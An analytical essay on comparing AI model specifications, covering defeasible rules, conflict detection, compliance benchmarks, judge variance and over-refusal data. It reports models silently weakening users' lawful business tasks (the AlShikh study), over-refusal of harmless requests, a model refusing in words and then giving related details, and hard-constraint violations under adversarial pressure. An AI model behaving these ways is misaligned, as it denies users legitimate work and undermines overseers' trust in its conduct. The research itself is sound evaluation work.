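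Suppose a shop's root policy requires every refund to have a manager's approval and be at most 100 euros. The shop adds an operational rule that limits refunds for first-time customers to 50 euros. Every refund that passes the shop's checks still complies with the root policy. If the shop then adds a rule that regular customers need no approval, their refunds still need it, because the root policy requires approval for every refund.

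The guarantee comes from the checkpoint rather than the shop's own rules. For example, a 40-euro refund without approval satisfies the shop's 50-euro rule but breaks the root policy. In the terms used earlier, K and P together trivially imply K, while P alone implies K only if P is strict enough. An auditor who has tested an agent only against the shop's rules therefore doesn't know whether it complies with the root policy. Knowing that every refund went through a working checkpoint is enough to sign off on that policy. Wu and colleagues leave it to whoever installs the checkpoint to ensure that agents can't bypass it.

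OpenAI's root rules are meant to have the same kind of dominance, since no message may override them or affect how the model interprets them. But Wu and colleagues' checkpoint is a separate program whose decisions the agent cannot change by arguing. Under the Model Spec, the model itself has to interpret the root rules while it reads messages that may be written to talk it out of following them, so dominance is one more requirement that the model might fail to meet.

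### When an instruction can switch off a rule

Most of the Model Spec works differently. OpenAI describes it as a fairly small set of rules that nobody can override and a larger set of defaults, which are OpenAI's best guess at what people want when they haven't said. An instruction can switch off a default, so adding an instruction can permit something that was previously forbidden.

Logicians call this kind of reasoning non-monotonic. In ordinary, monotonic logic, adding premises never invalidates a conclusion. With defaults, new information can force us to withdraw one. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025) uses a policy language, designed by Michael Gelfond and Jorge Lobo, that explicitly distinguishes strict rules, which have no exceptions, from defeasible rules, which begin with "normally". A policy writer can also state that one defeasible rule takes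 priority over another.

Their example is a self-driving car with two rules that normally apply. The car may cross an intersection when the light turns green, and it may not exceed a speed limit of under 55 miles per hour by more than 5. The speed rule takes priority. If we know only that the light is green, we can conclude that the car may go. If we then learn that it would be crossing at 20 miles per hour over the limit, we have to withdraw that conclusion, although the light is still green and the rules haven't changed.

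For the Model Spec, the new information is often an instruction. One of its guidelines is to avoid swearing, and OpenAI notes that a user implicitly overrides it by asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate. Suppose a games company uses the model to play a pirate captain. The company's prompt at first contains only the rules of the game, but the company then adds an instruction that the captain must curse in every line. Later, for an event at a school, it sends another message telling the captain not to curse.

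| Developer's latest instruction on language | Clean greeting | Greeting with a curse | Instructions for making a bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| curse in every line | forbidden | allowed | forbidden |
| do not curse | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |

The first new instruction replaces the set of allowed greetings with a different one, and the second restores the original. If lower rules could only narrow what is allowed, the greeting with a curse could not have become acceptable. The last column stays the same because it depends on a root rule.

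Before the company added the instruction about cursing, an auditor could have concluded that any model that complied with the Model Spec in this game would also satisfy a school's rule against bad language. Once the company added the instruction, the auditor had to withdraw that conclusion, even though OpenAI had not changed the Model Spec.

A specification can still be a fixed set of behaviors, as long as the record of each behavior includes the instructions the model received. The Model Spec then allows some conversations in which the model curses on request, and forbids similar ones in which it curses without being asked. Each default works like an assume-guarantee contract. For the default of clean language, the guarantee is clean language and the assumption is that nobody has asked for anything else. An instruction to curse makes the assumption false, so the model satisfies the default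 vacuously. A comparison of the default with the school's rule has to take this assumption into account.

The assumption that a default still applies is easy to check when only an explicit instruction can override it, because an auditor can look for one in the transcript. It is harder to check for guidelines, which context can override implicitly, because two people can disagree about whether a conversation called for swearing. OpenAI does not allow implicit overrides of some important defaults, such as truthfulness and objectivity, because they "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". For its own consumer products, including ChatGPT, it also commits to the principle that customization should never override anything above the guideline level, except where the law requires it. The same default can therefore support a stronger conclusion about ChatGPT than about another company's product built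 on the same model.

The October 2026 revision probably makes the assumptions harder to check. It adds a subsection on how the model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people want. An auditor would then need the memories as well as the transcript to know which defaults applied.

Following the company's instruction ensures that the model complies with the Model Spec on cursing, because the Model Spec requires it to follow instructions that apply. But the instruction covers only cursing, so a captain who curses in every line, as the company asked, could still violate the Model Spec by lying to players about what an upgrade costs.

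### Contradictory and ambiguous specifications

A ranking can resolve conflicts between levels, but two rules at the same level can also conflict. If no behavior satisfies both, the specification is contradictory. It then formally implies every other specification, because no system can satisfy it while violating another specification.

Gelfond and Lobo's policy language gives the same result in another form. A policy's "answer sets" are, roughly, the complete and consistent sets of conclusions that its rules support in a given situation. The policy entails a conclusion if every answer set contains it. If a policy has no answer sets, none can exclude a conclusion, so the policy entails every conclusion, including both that the car may cross and that it may not.

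A contradiction in one rare situation can make a specification impossible to satisfy. Suppose a shop requires its agent to refund every faulty product and never to give a refund without a receipt. The two rules are compatible until a customer brings back a faulty product without a receipt, and then the agent must break one of them. An agent open to the public can't prevent such a customer from turning up, so strictly speaking, no such agent satisfies the policy. Among such agents, satisfying the policy therefore implies keeping customers' medical records secret, although the policy doesn't mention medical records.

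A rule for resolving the conflict fixes this. OpenAI has such a rule for its highest level, where the model should default to inaction if two root principles conflict. This works as long as neither principle requires the model to act, which is usually the case because most root rules are prohibitions. The shop could likewise give the receipt rule priority. It would then be possible to satisfy the policy, and only the implications that really follow from it would remain.

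An ambiguous specification has more than one meaning, rather than none. Tummala and Inclezan give the example of two defeasible rules that apply in the same situation, one permitting an action and the other forbidding it, with no priority between them. The policy then has two answer sets. The action is permitted in one and forbidden in the other, so the policy entails neither conclusion. They consider such a policy badly designed and leave how an agent should handle it to future work.

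The ambiguity of ordinary language can cause the same problem even when no rules conflict. "Refunds above 100 euros need approval" could apply to each refund or to the total a customer receives in a session. Suppose another document forbids paying a customer more than 150 euros in a session without approval. The first rule implies the second if it applies to the total, but not if it applies to each refund, because the agent could then make two unapproved refunds of 80 euros in one session.

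Whether an ambiguous document implies another depends on what complying with it means. If the agent complies with the document on every reading, an auditor can rely on whatever follows from any of them. If the agent complies on only one reading and the auditor does not know which, the auditor can rely only on conclusions that follow from all of them. It would be a serious mistake to test the agent on the lenient reading and then draw a conclusion that follows only from the strict one.

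Examples can make a specification less ambiguous, but only if they are hard enough. An example rules out an interpretation of the specification only if that interpretation gives the wrong answer to it. Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the October 2026 Model Spec is that several considerations already settle the answers to many of its new examples, so these examples do not show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases.

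### Searching for conflicts with 300,000 queries

To find out how common such problems are in a real document, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, looked for situations in which principles conflict. They started from a list of 3,307 values, such as social equity and business effectiveness, that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and generated more than 300,000 queries that each made it hard to satisfy two of these values at once. In one query, an internet company that serves wealthy cities and poor rural areas asks whether to charge the poorer customers less.

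Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the queries. Other models scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favoring it), and the standard deviation of the twelve scores measured disagreement. At least two models differed meaningfully on more than 220,000 queries. On more than 70,000, the divergence was much greater, with some models favoring a value and others opposing it. For example, Claude Opus 4 argued for lower prices in poor areas, while GPT-4.1 stressed profitability.

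This disagreement alone is weak evidence about any one document, because the models came from four companies with different aims. Zhang and colleagues ran a more informative test on five OpenAI models, using the Model Spec of the time. All five models violated the spec on the same query 5 to 13 times more often when the query had produced high disagreement than when it had not. If the models give varied answers and all of them violate the spec, there may be no answer that complies.

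Those cases revealed apparent contradictions. The Model Spec told models to assume that users have good intentions, but it also restricted dangerous information. If a user asks for something risky that might be for legitimate research, helping could enable harm, while refusing denies the user the benefit of the doubt. Some of these conflicts may not be strict contradictions. If one principle outranks the other, the ranking resolves the conflict and the models got it wrong. Shared weaknesses in training could also make all five models fail together, even if a compliant answer existed.

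The evidence of ambiguity is more direct. Three models, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether answers complied with the Model Spec. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, a model pushed back on a request instead of transforming the user's text. Gemini judged the response compliant because the Model Spec compares the model to a conscientious employee, who may raise objections. Claude judged it noncompliant because the user had only asked for a transformation, which the Model Spec allows. Both judged the same answer against the same document, so they must have disagreed about what the document requires.

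Zhang and colleagues acknowledge limitations in their study. The list of values came from conversations with Claude, and Claude models did most of the scoring. Differences between models can come from their training data and methods rather than from gaps in a specification. The queries were deliberately difficult, so the results do not show how often ordinary users run into a contradiction. OpenAI has revised the Model Spec at least four times since the study and may have removed some of the conflicts.

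### Judgment or firm rules

Developers can respond to such conflicts by writing more rules or by relying more on the model's judgment. Anthropic mostly takes the second approach in its constitution. It argues that rules cannot anticipate every situation, and that a model that follows them rigidly will sometimes do harm when they do not serve their purpose. A model that understands the reasons behind a rule can handle cases the rule's author never considered. Anthropic still keeps a few absolute prohibitions for actions so dangerous that reliability matters more than flexibility. It grants that rules make violations easier to identify and models harder to manipulate.

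OpenAI has moved somewhat in the same direction. It removed much of its detailed guidance on style in the October 2026 revision. As models take more consequential actions, OpenAI wants them to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". It had already acknowledged in March that rules could not capture everything that matters, including skills such as communicating uncertainty and avoiding bad surprises.

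But OpenAI also makes the case for explicit rules. It argues that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where there is an objective standard of success, but that intelligence alone can't settle how to trade one value against another, because people disagree about the right answer. If the only rule were "be helpful and safe", the model would decide for itself what to refuse, and the public would have nothing specific to debate or correct. Published rules also let people tell whether a surprising response is a mistake or what OpenAI intended. Explicit rules can make a model's behavior more predictable, even if it could work out a good answer without them.

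Both companies combine firm limits with a lot of discretion, so their positions are closer than they look. They differ mainly on how much a developer should write down between the firm limits and what is left to discretion. Zhang and colleagues' results can support either side. A defender of rules can say that the contradictions and ambiguities need better drafting, and a defender of judgment can reply that no drafting will anticipate 300,000 awkward queries.

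Firm rules make it easier to infer compliance with one document from compliance with another. OpenAI's standard for a good rule is that one reader can write a response that another reader recognizes as clearly following or breaking it. A rule that meets this standard defines a set of allowed behaviors, which we can compare with the set another document allows. An instruction to use good judgment defines such a set only once someone has decided what good judgment requires in each case. Two competent auditors could decide differently, and would then disagree about which other specifications a compliant model would also satisfy.

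## Two developers' specifications applied to the same models

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution both describe how a model should behave, so anyone can test any model against either, even a model from a third company. A buyer who knows a model's score on one may hope to skip testing it on the other. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers around the world have begun to publish such documents, so more buyers will face this choice.

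Rhodes and Singer (2026) applied both specifications to the same six models in *BMMS*. BMMS, the Behavioral Misalignment Metric Suite, is a set of measurements that takes any rulebook as input and estimates how well a model complies with it. The models ranked in almost the same order on both specifications. That helps a buyer who wants to compare models, but it doesn't show that a model that complies with one specification will comply with the other.

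### Which rules a model can break

Rhodes and Singer extracted 1,003 obligations from eleven documents. Besides the two specifications, they used financial conduct rules, laws on AI transparency, two analytical reports and an industry group's acceptable-use policy. Many of these obligations fall on firms or committees, so a model can neither obey nor break them. Rhodes and Singer kept an obligation only if one reply or one tool call by an AI assistant was enough to obey or break it. Three AI judges, each from a different company, voted on each obligation. At least two judges accepted 489 obligations, and all three accepted 309.

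The judges admitted 68.0% of the rules from the developers' specifications, 32.3% from the transparency laws, 25.4% from conduct regulation and 16.0% from the analytical reports. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act shows why the legal figures are so low. A model can easily tell people that they are talking to an AI, but the article requires the provider to design the system so that people find out. Rhodes and Singer had predicted that 60% to 90% of the article's obligations would qualify, but only 39.3% did.

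A human expert checked 60 of the judges' votes without knowing the outcomes. For the developers' specifications, the expert agreed with 17 of 18 acceptances but would also have accepted 10 of the 18 items the judges rejected. Much of a specification describes the assistant's behavior without stating it as a rule, and the judges tended to reject such passages even though a model can violate them. Correcting for both kinds of error raises the specifications' rate to 82.0% and lowers the analytical reports' rate to 8.0%. These corrections rest on one person's view of a few dozen items, but they suggest that the judges did not create the gap between specifications and other documents.

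Rhodes and Singer also left 88 of the admitted rules out of the test, all but one of them from the two specifications, because testing them would have meant asking models for content that providers prohibit. They argue that models obey such rules most reliably, so leaving them out lowers the scores. The test therefore also provides little evidence about whether models follow some of the most important prohibitions in either document. The final test covered 397 rules, 295 of them from the specifications.

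### Why almost everyone's own specification looks easy or hard

For each rule, every model answered the same four prompts: a direct request, a realistic scenario, a borderline case and an attempt to pressure the model into a violation. Claude Opus 4.5 judged the responses. Violations counted in full, marginal responses counted half, and refusals to engage were excluded from the score. Rules containing words such as "must" carried more than three times the weight of rules containing "should".

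Two of the models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were Anthropic's, and one, GPT-4o, was OpenAI's. The other three, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, came from companies that had written neither document. Several of the models are old: the GPT-4o version dates from August 2024, sixteen months before the version of the Model Spec used in the test, and the Claude versions date from autumn 2025.

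| Model | Score on the Model Spec | Score on Claude's constitution | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.6 | 94.0 | 13.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.7 | 91.8 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 | 79.2 | 12.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66.4 | 74.8 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.6 | 77.9 | 12.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.1 | 71.2 | 8.1 |

Every model scored higher on Anthropic's constitution than on OpenAI's specification, including GPT-4o and the three models with no connection to either company. The Claude models' higher scores on the constitution therefore don't show on their own that Anthropic trained them to follow it. The three unconnected models scored 9.6 points higher on average, an estimate of how much easier the constitution was as a test. Subtracting this leaves an advantage of 3.8 points for Haiku and 2.5 for Sonnet. GPT-4o scored 2.7 points lower on its own developer's specification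 than the difference in difficulty would predict.

The confidence intervals for all three figures include zero. Rhodes and Singer conclude that models do not meaningfully favor their own developer's specification, which is a little stronger than the data support. Haiku's interval runs from −1.6 to 9.1 points, so a sizable advantage remains possible. The estimate of difficulty is also uncertain, since the gains of the three unrelated models ranged from 8.1 to 12.3 points, and that spread is larger than any of the advantages the estimate is used to calculate.

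A specification can be hard to satisfy because its rules are demanding or because they conflict. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) searched the Model Spec for pairs of rules with the same authority that no response could satisfy together. They divided the text into 405 rules, had a language model look for conflicts and confirmed five of its thirteen candidates by hand. In one of the five, a user submits code with a syntax error and asks the model to add explanatory comments and reply only with code. One rule requires the model to leave everything else in the text unchanged, and another requires it to produce code that runs.

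Such a conflict can lower every model's score, and the models' behavior won't reveal it if they all resolve it the same way. But five conflicting pairs among 405 rules probably account for little of a ten-point difference between documents.

### Failures on hard constraints

Averages can hide failures on the rules that matter most, so Rhodes and Singer looked separately at hard constraints, which they identified by words such as "must" and "shall". Tested on its own developer's specification, GPT-4o violated these constraints on 58 of 160 prompts, or 36.2%. Sonnet did so on 3 of 87 and Haiku on none of 88. GPT-4o broke 70.7% of the hard constraints at least once, compared with 9.1% for Sonnet and none for Haiku.

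This contrast again partly reflects the difference between the documents, since OpenAI's model was tested against one and Anthropic's models against the other. On the Model Spec's hard constraints, the two Claude models had violation rates of 19.5% and 19.1%. GPT-4o's rate was still almost twice as high, even though its own developer wrote the document.

In the test, Haiku broke none of the constitution's hard constraints, but it broke the Model Spec's on almost a fifth of prompts. The constitution supplied only about 22 such rules, so the clean record doesn't prove that Haiku always obeys them. Still, an auditor could not have relied on that record instead of testing Haiku on the Model Spec.

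GPT-4o's age explains some of its failures. Rhodes and Singer also ran GPT-5.5, from April 2026, on the direct and adversarial prompts. It violated 31.7% of the Model Spec's hard constraints, compared with 41.5% for GPT-4o and 22.0% and 23.2% for the Claude models on the same prompts. The newer model closed about half the gap between GPT-4o and the Claude models. OpenAI has since rewritten the Model Spec, so these figures don't measure compliance with the current text.

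All of the violation rates are probably too high, because Rhodes and Singer sometimes omitted a qualification when they turned passages into rules. For example, they omitted one prohibition's exemption for cases where obeying it would enable a more severe harm. A model that correctly relied on the exemption would have failed the test even though it complied with the document.

Scores also varied a great deal within a single model. GPT-4o scored 70.8 on the two specifications together but only 46.1 on the AI transparency laws, so its score on the developers' specifications would have been a poor guide to how it handled legal duties. Haiku scored 84.9 and 74.8, but that difference could be chance because only 19 rules came from the laws.

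The models differed even more under pressure. GPT-4o's score fell by 21.3 points between the direct requests and the adversarial ones, while the Claude models' scores barely changed. Haiku complied at all four levels of pressure on 59.2% of rules, Sonnet on 57.7%, GPT-4o on 28.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 15.6%. These figures are a better measure than the averages of whether a model satisfies a specification, because a single violation means it doesn't. By that standard, no model came close to satisfying either document.

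### The same ranking with different failures

The models rank in the same order under both specifications, except that Gemma and Llama swap places. A ranking depends only on total scores, so a model that is generally better at following instructions and resisting pressure will tend to score higher on both documents, even if it breaks quite different rules in each. The similar rankings therefore don't show that the documents require much the same behavior, or that doing well on one causes a model to do well on the other.

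Suppose an auditor judges the same 100 responses against documents A and B, and 90 comply with A while 80 comply with B. If the 10 responses that break A also break B, then 80 comply with both, which is 89% of the 90 that comply with A. If no response breaks both documents, then 30 responses break one of them and 70 comply with both, which is 78% of the 90 that comply with A.

In general, if a is the pass rate on A and b is the pass rate on B, the pass rate on B among responses that comply with A lies between

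max(0, a + b − 1) / a and min(a, b) / a.

The two pass rates don't determine where in this range the true figure lies. If failures on A and B were statistically independent, the figure would be 80% in the example, but there is no reason to expect that. Some prompts are hard under any document, which raises the figure, and some put the documents in conflict, which lowers it.

| Model | Complies with A | Complies with B | Possible compliance with B among responses that comply with A |
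|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 80% | 78% to 89% |
| Y | 80% | 70% | 63% to 88% |
| Z | 70% | 60% | 43% to 86% |

These three imaginary models rank in the same order on both documents, but more than half of model Z's responses that comply with A could still break B. The range of possible overlap widens as pass rates fall. If both pass rates were 50%, anywhere from 0% to 100% of the responses that comply with A could also comply with B.

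If the same responses comply with A more often than with B, some must comply with A and break B, so A does not imply B. The example has at least 10 such responses. Pass rates cannot establish that A does imply B, however. If both pass rates were 90%, the share of A-compliant responses that also comply with B could be anywhere from 89% to 100%.

Rhodes and Singer's scores do not fit this formula, because they weight the rules and give half credit for marginal responses. A more basic problem is that the judge compared each response only with the rule that its prompt was designed to test. Nobody judged the same response against both specifications, so the study contains no direct evidence of how often responses that complied with one also complied with the other. Rhodes and Singer have released the records of their test, so another researcher could gather this evidence fairly easily by judging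 the stored responses against the other document's rules and counting how many comply with both, without running the models again.

An overall ranking can also mislead a buyer who cares about one requirement. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave fifteen current models 145 lawful, clear business tasks, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated, and measured how often each model silently weakened or changed what the user had asked for. Claude Opus 5.5 did so on 42.8% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 on 29.7%, while the other thirteen models averaged 5.8%. These Claude models are newer than the ones Rhodes and Singer tested, and AlShikh tested neither specification. Still, a buyer could not have foreseen this behavior from the older Claude models' lead on both documents.

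Testers can learn what is distinctive about a document only from prompts where its guidance differs from ordinary good behavior. *Constitutional Adherence*, a test summary that Anthropic published in April 2026, describes how Anthropic briefed an AI investigator on 40 areas in which the constitution's guidance differs from what a generally well-behaved model would do by default. The investigator then built scenarios that forced a choice between the two. Scores ran from −3 for a clear violation to +3 for complete alignment, with 0 for competent but unremarkable behavior.

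Anthropic later reported that Claude Opus 5 scored particularly high on adherence to the constitution. The test's scenarios leave out much of what the constitution and the Model Spec share. If the test works as intended, a high score is therefore good evidence that a model follows the constitution specifically, but weak evidence about whether it follows the Model Spec.

### SpecEval and OpenAI's own test

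Two earlier projects had measured leading models against their own developers' specifications, although Rhodes and Singer believed that they were the first to do so. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models from six developers on 118 statements, with 20 prompts per statement. They proposed as a minimum standard that a developer's model should satisfy the developer's specification, as judged by another copy of the same model. Anthropic's models met this standard on 81.6% of prompts, OpenAI's on 75.9% and Google's on 64%.

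The gap of nearly 20 percentage points is between developers, not between one model's scores on its own specification and a rival's. Each developer's figure combines a different model, document and judge, so the gap could come from any of them. The judge is a less likely explanation, because averaging the verdicts of three judges gave similar results. But the documents differed a lot. For Google, Ahmed and colleagues used rules written in 2022 for Sparrow, a research chatbot, and for Anthropic they used principles from 2023, long before the current constitution.

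SpecEval also includes an example of models doing well on a specification overall but badly on one part of it. The Claude models complied with OpenAI's specification more often than OpenAI's own models did, but they did poorly on its statement about refusals. Under that statement, a refusal should be a brief apology and a brief statement of inability, usually in one sentence. Claude models often gave longer refusals, with commentary that could seem judgmental. A company that needed short refusals would have chosen the wrong model if it had looked only at overall compliance.

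OpenAI's test covers only its own models and its Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts, written with the help of AI models, that test 225 specific clauses. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, o3 80% and GPT-5 Instant 82%. GPT-5 Thinking did best at 89%, ahead of two later models, GPT-5.3 Instant (84%) and GPT-5.4 Thinking (87%).

Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because the figures don't weight prompts by importance or by how often such situations arise. The prompts were mostly simple, everyday requests without tools or deliberate pressure. GPT-4o's 72% is close to the 66.9 it scored in Rhodes and Singer's test, but this means little because the two tests used different prompts, judges and ways of counting.

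The three studies also divided OpenAI's specification differently. Ahmed and colleagues worked with 46 statements, Guo and Wolfe with 225 clauses, and Xie and colleagues with 405 rules. They used different versions of the document, but much of the variation in these numbers comes from deciding what counts as one rule. If a tester takes a rule that a model often violates and splits it into five, the model's average score falls even though its behavior hasn't changed.

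### The judge as part of the specification

A test counts the responses that a particular judge accepts, which may differ from those the document allows. Let A_J be the set of responses that judge J accepts under document A. A score on A is therefore a score on A_J, and another judge may accept a different set. Even if A implies B, a response that J wrongly accepts under A may violate B.

Rhodes and Singer measured how much this matters by giving stored responses to two other judges. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored the models 3.7 points higher on average than Claude Opus 4.5 had, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored them 9.8 points lower. Gemma 2 9B's scores varied the most between judges, with a range of 21.6 points. On a sample of 40 prompts that tested the Model Spec's hard constraints, GPT-4o's violation rate was 35.0% with Claude as the judge, 22.5% with Gemini and 42.5% with GPT-5.4.

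The order of the models hardly changed from judge to judge. The Google and OpenAI judges ranked the models identically, and each disagreed with Claude about the order of only one pair of models, which were 2 points apart. Rhodes and Singer also found no clear signs that Claude had favored Anthropic's models. They therefore advise trusting the rankings and quoting an absolute score only with its range across judges.

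That advice works for choosing between models, but the range of possible compliance with B depends on absolute scores. In the earlier example, suppose a stricter judge scores the same model against the same two specifications, and the pass rate on B falls from 80% to 70%. The share of A-compliant responses that also comply with B then lies between 67% and 78%, rather than between 78% and 89%.

Some disagreements arise because the text is unclear. OpenAI's specification included a statement that models should try to prevent imminent harm, but also that they should give only generic advice with a disclaimer. In SpecEval, the judges failed models that explained how to perform CPR, although CPR could have saved the person's life. Ahmed and colleagues blame the wording and say the judges followed its letter over its spirit. Either way, the models failed a rule that presumably differs from the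 one OpenAI intended.

A test can also contradict the policy behind it. In its safety report on GPT-5.5, OpenAI traced a low score on hateful content to requests to translate hateful text. OpenAI's policies allow those translations, so the model lost points for permitted behavior.

Guo and Wolfe gave their judge, GPT-5 Thinking, the Model Spec, the conversation and a short rubric explaining what compliance meant for that prompt. They say that the Model Spec should be enough in theory, but that the rubrics made the judgments more accurate in practice. The judge graded each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the response passed if the median was at least 6. The rubrics and the pass mark therefore help define what the test requires. If OpenAI had set the pass mark at 5, more responses might have passed under the same Model Spec.

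Anyone who compares scores across documents should therefore hold the judge, its instructions and the pass mark fixed, or at least report them. OpenAI warns that scores from its earlier safety reports are generally not comparable with its latest ones, because its policies, graders and datasets keep changing. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan, a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, says that different developers' results may not be comparable even when the developers claim to test the same behavior. Chan also worries that pressure to publish good scores could lead developers to write vaguer rules or drop the difficult ones. Their models would then pass more often, but each pass would rule out less behavior and so be weaker evidence of compliance with any other document.

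## Rules to refuse, to help and to treat people alike

A model that refuses every request satisfies any list of prohibitions but fails any duty to help. Therefore, no list of prohibitions, however long, implies a duty to help.

Here, a prohibition is a rule that a model can always satisfy by declining. A rule's wording doesn't settle whether it is a prohibition. A model can obey "Do not refuse lawful requests" only by helping, so that rule is not a prohibition, even though it is worded like one.

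### The process that does nothing

This model's formal counterpart comes from Communicating Sequential Processes (CSP), Hoare's notation for describing systems by the events they take part in. *CSP Refinement*, a chapter of the manual for the checking tool FDR, defines several ways to compare a process with a specification.

The simplest kind of refinement compares traces. In CSP, a trace is the sequence of events a process has performed up to some point in a run, so every process has the empty trace. Process Q is a traces refinement of P if every trace of Q is also a trace of P. The process STOP never performs any event, so its only trace is the empty one, and it is a traces refinement of every process.

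Failures refinement also accounts for the events a process can refuse. A failure is a pair (s, X), where s is a trace and X is a set of events that the process can refuse after s. Q is a failures refinement of P if every failure of Q is also a failure of P. Refusing an event here means blocking it, which is different from sending a message such as "I can't help with that".

Suppose a specification requires an assistant to answer requests for recipes and decline requests for bombs. The events are *recipe*, *bomb*, *answer* and *decline*. A silent assistant accepts either request and then does nothing, so its traces are the empty sequence, ⟨recipe⟩ and ⟨bomb⟩. The specification has these traces too, because even a helpful assistant receives a request before it replies. The silent assistant therefore passes the comparison of traces.

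But the silent assistant also has the failure (⟨recipe⟩, {answer}), because after a recipe request it can block the answer forever. The specification does not have this failure, so failures refinement rejects the silent assistant. The other assistants in the table all decline requests for bombs.

| Assistant | Response to a recipe request | Traces refinement | Failures refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
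| reliable | answers | passes | passes |
| silent | never replies | passes | fails |
| unreliable | sometimes answers, sometimes never replies | passes | fails |
| polite refuser | declines | fails | fails |

The unreliable assistant has exactly the same traces as the reliable one, so comparing traces cannot distinguish them. The polite refuser fails both tests because declining a request, unlike staying silent, adds an event to the trace, and ⟨recipe, decline⟩ is not a trace of the specification.

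Complete records solve this problem. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) represent every run as an infinite sequence of states, in which a system that has stopped repeats its final state forever. The silent assistant then has a run in which a request is never answered, which violates what they call guaranteed service, the requirement that every request eventually gets a response. If behaviors are complete records, the test P ⊆ Q works for duties to help as well as for prohibitions. An auditor who uses this test needs logs that include abandoned requests and timeouts, which a file of the model's replies would omit.

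*Translating between models of concurrency* (Mestel and Roscoe, 2019) similarly shows how to turn failures refinement and several more detailed comparisons into tests of trace inclusion. FDR can also detect a process that works internally forever without producing anything, as an agent might if it never stopped reasoning. FDR checks every reachable pair of a specification state and an implementation state, so the number of pairs must be finite. Such a check may be feasible for a program that controls an agent's workflow, but hardly for the agent's language model.

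### Over-refusal and harmful compliance

A test that contains only harmful requests rewards a model for refusing everything. Testers can correct for this by also measuring over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests in 21 open-weight models.

Safer models don't always refuse more harmless requests on OR-Bench, a set of prompts that includes harmless requests resembling dangerous ones. Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures, refusing 0.80% of harmless requests and responding unsafely to 0.16% of harmful ones. Airavata-7B did badly on both, with 40.70% and 11.70%. Two other models did suggest a trade-off. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.26% of harmless requests but responded unsafely to 29.71% of harmful ones, while Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless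 requests and responded unsafely to 0.30% of harmful ones.

Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.032. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a model's refusal rate provides essentially no information about its vulnerability to harmful requests. That is a little strong, because with so few models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.4. The ratings from their two AI judges also differed substantially on harmful compliance, although they were close on over-refusal. Still, Airavata's results show that a model can refuse very often and be unsafe.

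Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports both measures for much newer models. Anthropic sent each model harmful and harmless requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. It tested the models without a system prompt and then with the one used in claude.ai, its chat product.

| Model | Safe responses to harmful requests, no system prompt | Safe responses, claude.ai | Harmless requests refused, no system prompt | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai |
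|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

The system prompt made all four models safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. So there can be a tradeoff within each model even if there is no correlation across models. Here the increase in over-refusal was small compared with the reduction in harmful responses. Fable 5.1's rate of harmful responses fell from 5.33% to 0.47%, while its over-refusal rate rose from zero to about one request in 300.

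Refusing a request in words doesn't always satisfy a prohibition, either. Fable 5.1 tended to decline an explicit request and then give related practical details. In one scenario, it would not name a dose for an injection but explained how to make the injection safer. A tester who only looked for a refusal at the start of each response would have missed this pattern. Anthropic says its grading is deliberately conservative and flagged many responses that discouraged drug use.

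Average refusal rates can also hide differences in how a model treats different people. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, about twice its overall rate. An older Llama model refused to respond to a user who wrote about being proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that the response might seem discriminatory.

### Mirrored prompts

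A duty to help already forbids those refusals. Equal treatment adds a separate requirement when each response is acceptable on its own. Suppose a model writes a vivid essay in favor of stricter gun laws and an accurate but flat essay against them, full of caveats. A reviewer might approve either essay, but together they favor stricter laws.

In 2025 Anthropic published Paired Prompts, a test for this problem in which a model is asked for the same kind of help from opposing political positions. According to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which reuses the method, the dataset spans 60 broad categories and nine types of task.

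*Clash of Languages* (2026) uses Anthropic's grading rubric to study how political neutrality changes with the language of the prompt. An AI judge reads both conversations in a pair and picks one of three verdicts on even-handedness. It also grades each conversation separately for refusal, on a five-level scale, and for hedging, such as caveats and opposing arguments. The difference between the two sides' grades is the "con–pro gap". A positive gap means the model was less compliant, or hedged more, when arguing against a position than when arguing for it. A single conversation's grade is therefore evidence of bias only when compared with the other side's grade.

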